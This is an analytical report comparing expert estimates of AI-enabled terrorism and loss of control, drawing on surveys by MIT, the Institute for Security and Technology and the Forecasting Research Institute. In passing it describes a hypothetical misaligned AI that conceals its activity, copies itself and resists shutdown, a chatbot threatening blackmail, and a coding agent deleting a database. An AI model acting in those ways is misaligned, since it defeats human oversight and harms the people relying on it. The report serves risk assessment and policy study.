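# Comparing AI-enabled terrorism with loss of control as catastrophic risks

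## The two scenarios and how experts estimate them

AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause deaths on a very large scale. In AI-enabled terrorism, people with a political or ideological cause use AI to help them kill. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Several research groups have asked experts how likely or how worrying these dangers are, partly because governments want to know where to direct their limited money and attention first.

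Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 72 percent of them put "adversarial misuse" of AI among their top three threats to the country, more than chose any other threat. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. These answers can look contradictory, because a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI sounds like it should rank as the top threat.

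The respondents' answers can be consistent. Someone could expect AI to slip out of human control at some point in the decade, expect the episode to be mild, and still worry more about an enemy with an AI-designed weapon. The two percentages alone therefore can't be used to rank the two dangers. A ranking also depends on how each danger is defined and what respondents were asked about it.

### AI-enabled terrorism

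AI-enabled terrorism is politically or ideologically motivated violence by non-state actors who use AI to plan, prepare or carry it out. Most of the studies concern attacks that could kill on a mass scale, but real cases have been smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket.

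In the kind of attack that worries experts, a handful of people in an apocalyptic sect, none of them scientists, might spend a year working with an AI system that answers their questions and helps them correct their mistakes. They might then release a contagious disease in an airport, and it could reach several countries before doctors recognize it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes weapons misuse as a chain from hazard (a model with dangerous knowledge) to event (the release) to consequence (mass injury and death). Humans supply the intent, and the AI system competently does what they ask.

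Terrorism is only one part of misuse, which covers any deliberate harmful use of AI by people. Criminals misuse AI for money, and states misuse it with budgets, laboratories and trained staff that terrorists rarely have. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative organizations, short of expertise and afraid of failed experiments, which can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. CSIS forecasts that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent, but that laboratory work, materials and hands-on skill will remain obstacles for anyone who wants a biological weapon.

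Surveys seldom separate terrorists from others who might misuse AI. "Adversarial misuse" in the security survey includes misuse by hostile states, and some respondents had American technological superiority in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 AI experts, has a category called "weapons & cyberattacks" that ranges from national autonomous weapons programs to lone individuals with off-the-shelf tools. Terrorism is one kind of misuse, so the probability that it causes a given level of harm can't be higher than the probability that misuse does, and may be much lower. A high estimate for misuse is therefore weak evidence about the risk from terrorists.

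### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have the abilities to undermine control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

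Suppose a company lets an AI system manage computing for banks and hospitals. During training, the system acquired a goal its designers never intended, and a shutdown would interfere with that goal. It conceals its activity and copies itself to machines the company does not own. By the time engineers notice, they cannot find all the copies, and shutting the system down would also cut off the hospitals' computing.

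The unintended goal in that story is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but either can occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. The chatbot was misaligned, because nobody had intended such output, but its developer could still control it. Conversely, a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape oversight, which could cause loss of control without misalignment. If that person were a terrorist, the event would belong to both scenarios.

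People can notice and fix an ordinary malfunction, such as a wrong answer or a botched task. A malfunction becomes loss of control only when they can't readily do so. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argue that "pure malfunctions", without any misalignment, could trigger a loss of control even if alignment had been solved.

Definitions vary beyond this core. Stix and colleagues found that only some require the loss of control to be permanent, and they sort the scenarios in the literature by degree, from minor deviations to human extinction. People could also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions, without any system seizing control. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this separately as "passive" loss of control, and Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as distinct risks. In the security survey, 39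 percent of respondents put "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" among their top three threats.

The one-in-three figure may depend on how respondents read the phrase "AI operates outside human control," which could describe anything from a test system that engineers switch off the same afternoon to the end of human government. The survey also closed on July 15, 2026, before AI developers began to disclose, later that month, incidents in which their models had broken out of test settings and acted against real systems. A practitioner answering in August might have read the phrase differently or given a different number.

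### Four kinds of question

Ranking questions are the easiest to answer. In the security survey, each respondent picked a top three, and the 72 percent is the share who included misuse, not an estimate of its probability. A threat that everybody placed third would score 100 percent without being anyone's main worry. The list of options matters too, because a danger split into four entries may scatter its votes. We also can't tell from a ranking whether people were thinking of likelihood, severity, or what their own job requires them to watch. Saeri and colleagues asked for both a top three and severity ratings, and the results differed. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns and twentieth in severity.

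Asking for a single probability shows how likely respondents think an event is, but only for the event exactly as worded. The security survey also asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and only 26 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. So the 33 percent for AI outside human control was not an estimate of mass death.

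Saeri and colleagues used a richer format, in which each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic) for each risk within their expertise. An expert who puts 15 points on "catastrophic" is giving that outcome a 15 percent chance. The format lets experts express uncertainty, and it yields two numbers: the share of points on the top level and an average severity from 1 to 5. The average can be the same for two risks that hardly anyone would call equally bad. A risk with all 100 points on "substantial," which for physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, scores 3. So does a risk with 50 points on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic," which can mean more than a million deaths.

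The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to its summary, the institute asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent if large language models (the systems behind chatbots) had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The second figure is a conditional forecast, meaning that it applies only if models reach those abilities. Someone who thought they had an even chance of doing so, and that the risk would otherwise stay at 0.3 percent, would put the overall risk at 0.9 percent.

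This 1.5 percent covers one year, while the security practitioners' 33 percent covers ten, so the two figures do not show that loss of control is 22 times as likely as an engineered epidemic. An event with a steady 1.5 percent chance each year has about a 14 percent chance of happening at least once in a decade, which closes much of the gap. Calculation cannot adjust for the rest, because the epidemic question includes a death toll and an assumption, and the control question includes neither.

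### Delphi panels, superforecasters and base rates

Saeri and colleagues collected the experts' answers with the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, which is a structured way of getting expert judgments where data are scarce. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. They repeated this step in November. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a definition differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

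A Delphi panel cannot check its answers against real outcomes. Panelists who see one another's estimates may converge because they have learned something or because they dislike disagreeing with the group.

Superforecasters are generalists whose claim to trust is their record of unusually accurate predictions on questions that have already resolved, mostly over short periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's recent *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts at predicting the results of a randomized trial on whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. This is evidence in their favor, though the trial was a much shorter-range question than whether a global catastrophe will occur this century. Experts and superforecasters disagree on the long-range questions. *Announcing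 “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, was 20 percent among experts and 9 percent among superforecasters.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them. If the true annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3 percent, ten years without one would be 97 percent likely. At 1.5 percent, it would still be 86 percent likely, so a decade without one would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Saeri and colleagues say that their probabilities summarize expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies," and that specialists in AI risk may tend to give high figures.

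Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Terrorism has a long history, though it includes very few mass-casualty biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent if AI gave many more science graduates the skills to make a pathogen and plan an attack. Severe loss of control has no such history, so estimates of it rest almost entirely on arguments about systems that may not exist yet. Saeri and colleagues name misalignment among the risks that are especially hard to estimate with good calibration because they lack base rates.

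### Means and medians

Once the answers are in, someone has to boil them down to one figure. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when they are in order. For estimates of catastrophe the two can be far apart, as with five invented experts who give the chance of a disaster from each scenario:

| Scenario | Five answers (percent) | Median | Mean |
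|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled terrorism | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 1, 1, 2, 6, 90 | 2 | 20 |

Terrorism is the greater danger by the median estimate, but loss of control is far greater by the mean, because one person answered 90. If that person had answered 10, the mean for loss of control would have dropped to 4 and the median would not have changed. Neither method is wrong. The median limits the effect of an outlier, but it can also hide a warning from someone who may have seen what the others missed, which the mean would preserve.

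Saeri and colleagues report means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the median for their control question, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its epidemic forecasts. A median can also mislead. The middle half of the security practitioners' answers on control ran from 15 to 75 percent, and the answers clustered toward both ends, so comparatively few practitioners gave an answer near the median of 33 percent.

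### Thresholds for a catastrophe

Every study or law also has to set a catastrophe threshold, the amount of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. The lowest in common use comes from California's SB 53 (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It applies the same threshold whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon or evades its developer's control. The highest come from the 2022 tournament, and the essay *The Extinction Tournament* explains its terms.

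| Threshold | Where it applies | Period or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | California's SB 53 | A single incident |
| More than 100,000 deaths | Forecasting Research Institute, biorisk study | Human-caused epidemic, annual risk in 2028 |
| More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale | Saeri and colleagues | Five years, to 2030 |
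| More than 10 million deaths | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Before 2050 |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years | 2022 tournament, in *The Extinction Tournament* | By 2100 |
| Extinction | 2022 tournament, which counted a population below 5,000; also Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | By 2100; within 50 years |

The tournament's definition of "catastrophe" requires about 16 million times as many victims as the Californian law's. It is doubtful that any event in recorded history would meet the tournament's standard. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Saeri and colleagues say their lower threshold is one reason their probabilities are so much higher than the tournament's.

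Deaths at least provide a common unit for comparison. Saeri and colleagues pair the million-death threshold with financial and political harms meant to be equally grave, but concede that these may not be equivalent. For example, their scale equates a permanent authoritarian regime with a million deaths, but they say it might be closer to 100 million.

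## The MIT study in which 272 experts rated both risks on one scale

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, a single panel answered the same question about both dangers. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the study with the University of Queensland and released the results in June 2026. On average, the panelists gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and misalignment about a 17 percent chance.

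The experts' estimate for misuse was slightly higher, at 21.0 percent, than their estimate for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, at 17 percent, but neither matches the scenario most readers will have in mind. The first covers misuse by armies and cybercriminals as well as terrorists, and the second applies whether or not people lose control of the AI. Both estimates also include financial catastrophes in which nobody dies.

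### The panel and its task

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, think tank or government AI agency, or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The remaining 109 or so of the 272 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

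Of the panelists who gave an affiliation, 45 percent worked at universities, while only twelve people worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data or the analysis. The paper has many co-authors, and a good number of them also sat on the panel. The co-authors include Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of security practitioners, and Ze Shen Chin, who wrote the paper on risk pathways. The literature on this question is small, and its sources are less independent of one another than they appear.

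The researchers took their 24 risks from an existing MIT catalog, which ranges from toxic content to mass-casualty weapons. Panelists estimated harm only for the risks in which they considered themselves expert. 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. They divided their 100 points twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and organizations make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations").

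Two details of the procedure may have affected how much panelists revised their answers between rounds. The form already contained their earlier answers, so the easiest choice was to leave them unchanged. Panelists also saw an AI-written summary of the anonymous comments alongside the comments themselves, and one panelist, commenting on misalignment, rebutted a view reported in that summary.

### A four-point lead

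The table shows the panel's average chance of catastrophe for weapons, misalignment and three other risks near the top.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
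| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

We inferred the 17 percent figure for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues list exact starting figures only for the five risks with the highest average severity, which don't include misalignment. But they say mitigation would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. Allowing for rounding, the starting figure must have been between 16 and 18 percent.

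The study gives 95 percent intervals calculated by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws new panels at random from the experts who answered, averages each panel's answers, and finds the range that contains 95 percent of those averages. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. The estimate for misalignment lies inside that range, so the two intervals overlap. The interval for dangerous capabilities, which a similar number of experts rated, runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. If the interval for misalignment is about as wide, it runs from roughly 12 to 22 percent.

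Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the risks is real. But with that assumed width, and with the two sets of raters treated as separate groups, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, as large as the gap itself. A different sample of experts from the same pool could plausibly have put misalignment first. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from which experts happened to take part. If the whole field exaggerates a risk, a larger panel would narrow the interval without correcting the exaggeration.

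Part of the gap may also come from which experts rated each risk. People who specialize in misalignment often do so because they think it could be disastrous, and the same may be true of people who study weapons. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. That would raise both figures, but not necessarily by the same amount.

One question avoided this problem because all 272 experts considered all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality" tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. Misalignment was not in the top five.

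This is better evidence than the four-point gap that the panel as a whole worried more about misuse, but it isn't overwhelming. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 percent of the panel. "Weapons and cyberattacks" was picked about twice as often as that, and nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out. The question was also about concern over harm in general, so a vote for this category could reflect a fear of more frequent hacking. One panelist's explanation was that AI tools are making it easier to become a cybercriminal or a fraudster.

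Experts who feared losing control of AI could choose among several categories when voting. One panelist worried that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too much to switch them off. That panelist put this fear under "loss of human agency and autonomy", suspected that "multi-agent risks" would be the mechanism, and named misalignment as a separate concern. Votes about misuse could also be split, since disinformation and fraud had their own categories, but only one category obviously covered an attack with a weapon.

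### Misalignment divides the experts

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) includes false information, which has a 12.8 percent chance of the worst outcome, but leaves out misalignment, which has a chance of about 17 percent. The five risks listed are actually those with the highest average severity, a score from 1 to 5 that covers all levels of harm. Misalignment has a lower average than false information, so the rest of its points must be lower on the scale.

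The comments fit that pattern. Some panelists doubted that current systems could be misaligned in this sense. One didn't think any existing AI tool could create its own goals, and another attributed the harm to human values "imprinted into the model". By contrast, one panelist expected, as a conservative estimate, that by 2030 AI systems would be able to finish tasks that take a software engineer one or two working weeks. This panelist thought a misaligned system with that ability could sustain an attack on critical infrastructure, and that its misalignment would probably go unnoticed at first. Another predicted that a growing number of narrow systems would each pursue profit or user engagement too single-mindedly and do a lot of moderate damage.

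An average of 17 percent can come from a panel in which everyone thinks the chance is about one in six, or from one in which most people think it's negligible and a minority think it's more likely than not. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" over how many points to give to catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the risks they disagreed about most. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. A government that treats 17 percent as the typical expert's view may therefore be planning around a number that few experts hold.

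### What the categories contain

The study has no separate category for terrorism or loss of control. Its category "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the use of AI to write malicious software and to create or improve weapons, including autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It also covers the use of weapons to cause mass harm.

Saeri and colleagues published five comments on this category, chosen partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. All five are mainly about cyberattacks. One mentions biological and chemical tools in passing, and none mentions terrorists. Five comments are a small sample, but they suggest that many of the 84 raters were thinking more of hackers than of an engineered epidemic. How much of the 21.0 percent belongs to terrorism is unknown.

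The misalignment category is broad in a different way, because it includes small conflicts with human goals as well as disastrous ones. One panelist gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to complete a task, then imagined the same mistake with an American aviation agency's passenger records. The panelist also described an AI system with access to laboratory equipment that creates a lethal virus while trying to solve a human problem. People could stop the coding agent in minutes, even if the damage was already done. The virus would be much harder to contain, but people might lose control of it and still control the AI.

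Misalignment is more likely to involve loss of control when the harm is at the top of the scale. A misaligned system that kills more than a million people has probably defeated some attempts to stop it. Financial harm is different, because thousands of agents could each make costly mistakes that add up to $100 billion without any of them escaping human control.

The "dangerous capabilities" category covers both misuse and misalignment. It includes AI systems whose abilities, such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, could do mass harm through malicious people, misaligned goals or plain failure. The authors put a harm under weapons if it requires a human to wield the AI, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally result from misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly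 belongs in both. Panelists' comments show the same overlap. One named chemical and biological misuse when explaining a concern about dangerous capabilities, and another counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

This makes the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities hard to interpret. If misuse (at 21.0 percent) and misalignment (at 17 percent) were independent routes to catastrophe, a category that fully covered both should score about 34 percent, the chance of at least one of them. The raters may have expected the two to occur together, or they may have read the category more narrowly. The three groups of raters also differed. Subtracting the weapons figure from the dangerous capabilities figure does not give the risk from misalignment. Adding up the rows doesn't work either. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic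 risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining them into an overall figure because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

### A catastrophe without deaths

Axios also described the result as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", which the panel did not estimate. Deaths are only one of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale. Large financial losses, power cuts across several countries, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state would also count as catastrophic. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panelists had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech's definitions page. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and injured nobody would therefore get the same severity rating as a pandemic.

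The financial threshold probably matters most for the weapons category, because cyberattacks are already expensive. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because estimates of current damage from cybercrime exceeded $10 billion. The change left a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", which starts at $100 billion. One panelist asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

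Even a threshold of $100 billion may have been too low. Over five years it is $20 billion a year, and the question did not say that the harm had to come from a single event. A panelist who did this arithmetic wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level, which would make the right answer 100 percent. Most of the raters can't have answered this way, or the average would be much higher than 21, but a few could have raised it substantially. If eight of the 84 had put all their points on "catastrophic" for this reason, they would have contributed nine and a half of the 21 points, more than twice the gap between weapons and misalignment.

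Saeri and colleagues raise a related concern that people may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top of the scale than a slow social change doing so. This could raise the ratings for weapons relative to those for more gradual ways of losing control.

It's also unclear how much of the harm AI has to be responsible for. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the study's authors, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they'd hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. A panelist rating a different risk similarly wondered whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI.

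The ambiguity affects the weapons figure more than the misalignment figure. Criminals and armies did enormous damage before they had AI, and some of the attacks they carry out with it would have succeeded anyway, whereas misaligned AI can't do any harm unless AI exists. If panelists counted every attack in which AI played a part, the weapons figure includes harm that no AI policy could have prevented, and the danger AI adds could be smaller for weapons than for misalignment. The survey didn't separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would have happened anyway, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

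### What mitigation would change

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for weapons fell by 9 percentage points and the estimate for misalignment by 8. Saeri and colleagues advise caution in using these drops to judge where effort would do the most good. Across the 24 risks, those with high starting estimates tended to fall furthest. Experts may believe that these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. But a high estimate also has more room to fall, since a risk that starts at 6 percent can't drop by 9 points. The researchers say their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

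Measuring each fall as a percentage of its starting figure removes some of the headroom effect. The figure for weapons fell by about 43 percent and the figure for misalignment by about 47 percent. Given the rounding and the width of the intervals, that difference is too small to give a government reason to prioritize either risk as easier to reduce. The researchers didn't ask about the cost or effectiveness of any particular measure, which a government would need to know.

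Panelists had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic mitigations" meant. The authors kept the description short because they feared that details such as a share of national income would anchor people's answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, and the comments suggest that they did. For misalignment, one panelist was counting on methods to detect AI systems that scheme against their developers, but expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress, which is an ambitious policy for a "pragmatic" mitigation. For cyberattacks, another imagined that attackers and defenders would both have AI, and that societies would get better at rebuilding, as people do in earthquake zones.

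After mitigation, weapons stood at 12 percent and misalignment at 9. The study's summary lists the five risks that stayed above 10 percent, which include weapons but not misalignment, though the two differ by only three percentage points.

The authors describe the 10 percent line as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. Environmental harm from AI, which only 34 experts rated, also came out at 12 percent.

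All 24 risks had at least a 5 percent estimated chance of catastrophe, even with mitigation. These included toxic content, which one panelist thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years but still gave "a small tail risk." Some people dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box out of habit or modesty. A panelist who rated overreliance on AI also wondered how much of the gap between the scenarios came from people subtracting a round number such as 5 or 10. If habits like these account for several points in every risk's estimate, we can learn very little from a difference between 12 and 9 percent.

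### Risk specialists and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists, despite their tendency to give high figures, because they doubted that generalist forecasters knew enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

The authors compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The panel's figure for weapons alone is 60 times the top of that range. The panel's much lower threshold for a catastrophe probably explains some of the gap. But nobody has asked both groups the same question, so it isn't possible to say how much is due to the threshold and how much to differences between the groups.

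The study also reports that its results agree, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. It cites a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose check, because the question's threshold is a thousandth of the study's for deaths but twice the study's for losses, and estimates of 3 percent and 30 percent would count as agreeing.

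If specialists exaggerate every risk by the same proportion, their percentages are too high but the order of the risks doesn't change. The order is less reliable if the exaggeration varies, and it could well be greater for misalignment, which has no track record to limit the estimates. The experts might also answer differently now, since they finished in November 2025, well before the break-outs that AI developers began to disclose in July 2026.

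## What US national security practitioners fear most

Only twelve members of the MIT panel worked for governments. The Institute for Security and Technology set out to survey people with government experience. Of its 111 respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council.

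Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 72 percent of practitioners put misuse among their top three threats, against 39 percent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. They also report a probability of 33 percent for AI outside human control but none for misuse, so we don't know which danger practitioners consider more likely.

### Who answered and who paid

The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It paid participants $150 to answer more than 70 questions, and 16 of them answered in an interview. Of the respondents with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Defense Department and 36 percent at the State Department. But the most common expertise was in technology or technology policy (55 percent), followed by defense (35 percent), and 85 percent dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The average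 colonel or diplomat spends much less time thinking about AI and might answer quite differently.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction", but sample size can't prevent this kind of bias. If people in AI policy networks worry more about AI than their colleagues do, recruiting more of them won't make the sample more representative.

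Few surveys have reached this group, so even a skewed sample is useful. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Bridget Williams, a co-author of the survey report, as saying that her own institute had found these people very difficult to reach. Williams works at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped develop the questions.

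The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It later published a newsletter about an OpenAI model's escape from containment under the headline *The most urgent warning shot yet*. The institute that ran the survey says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

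Respondents chose misuse far more often than loss of agency, despite the funder's interests. Any influence is more likely to have been on the choice of questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), which announced the partnership, already named "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" as a subject of study. That may be why practitioners were asked for a numerical estimate for loss of control but, as far as the published results show, not for a terrorist attack.

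### What the ranking measured

The list of threats gave AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons as examples of adversarial misuse. Automated disinformation came second, with 51 percent of respondents placing it in their top three. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, at 39 percent each.

These adversaries include hostile states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention China and Russia when discussing the 72 percent. In addition, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Some respondents who chose misuse must also have had terrorists in mind, but nobody asked which attackers they meant.

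The 39 percent is an equally rough measure of how many people fear losing control. The option describes people slowly giving up control, so someone who feared a sudden breakout might not have chosen it. Others with the same fear may have chosen cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In written comments, respondents blamed poor cybersecurity for both dangers because it could lead to loss of control of an AI system and to the theft of weapons designs. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose those near the top.

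In the survey, 87 percent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6 percent ranked this among their top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, calls this a "mismatch" and suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain it. But no such explanation is needed, because a person can be certain that AI can infer sensitive information and still worry more about three other threats. Similarly, a person can believe that humans could lose control of AI and still rank other threats higher.

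The same people who put the adversary first on the general list ranked two problems of human control above an adversary when the institute asked separately about the risks of bringing AI into the military. Their most common worry was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, which 62 percent put in their top three. The researchers gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. On that score, autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization came second, and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third.

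In both of those military risks, people hand over decisions or fail to keep up with them, but no AI system escapes. Still, the result makes it hard to conclude from the 72 percent that practitioners take human control lightly. The 42 people who answered the optional questions on nuclear weapons, mostly specialists in defense or in weapons of mass destruction, also feared an accidental launch caused by a false warning more than a deliberate strike.

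### One chance in three

The table sets the ranking beside the three probability questions.

| Subject | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | None given | 72% chose adversarial misuse; 39% chose humans ceding agency |
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or higher |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or higher; 26% said 10% or higher |
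| AI drives humanity extinct | 50 years | A majority said below 1% |

The report describes the event in the control question as AI operating outside human control, while the press release describes it as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The report doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, so it is unclear which wording respondents saw. The press release's wording would rule out brief escapes and make the 33 percent figure much more alarming.

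The press release also misstates the result. It says that 33 percent of respondents expect AI to escape control within ten years. In the report, 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave, and the accompanying chart plots probability forecasts. Half the respondents therefore put the chance at 33 percent or higher. If the press release were right, we would know that two-thirds of practitioners did not expect a loss of control, but a person in that group could have put the chance at 2 percent or at 45 percent.

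Between a quarter and a half of respondents thought a loss of control was more likely than not, since the top quarter of answers began at 75 percent and the median answer was below 50 percent.

Other accounts summarized the same answers differently. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) led with the number of respondents who met a low threshold, 10 percent. "Dozens" is accurate but modest, since 87 percent of the sample would be nearly a hundred people. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median of 33 percent doesn't support that, and at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 15 percent or lower.

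Respondents may have disagreed so much because they expected powerful AI to arrive at different times. The institute asked them when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. Most respondents therefore expected AGI within the ten-year window, so its timing can explain only part of the disagreement.

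Forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, may explain more. The median forecast was 2038, just after the ten-year window ends, and twenty respondents said AI would never reach it. Someone who thinks only a superintelligent system could permanently escape human control might give a low estimate for ten years and a high one for twenty.

The written comments suggest that respondents also had different events in mind when they considered loss of control. Some thought a true loss of control fairly improbable, or argued that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. Others described human oversight eroding unnoticed. One worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated" and which human skills had declined. Someone who counts that erosion as loss of control could reasonably answer 75 percent, while a colleague picturing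 a rogue machine answers 10 percent. A smaller group rejected the framing and accused companies of distorting the definition of AGI to attract investment.

Respondents also split over whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. Several said that no framework exists for acting on such signs.

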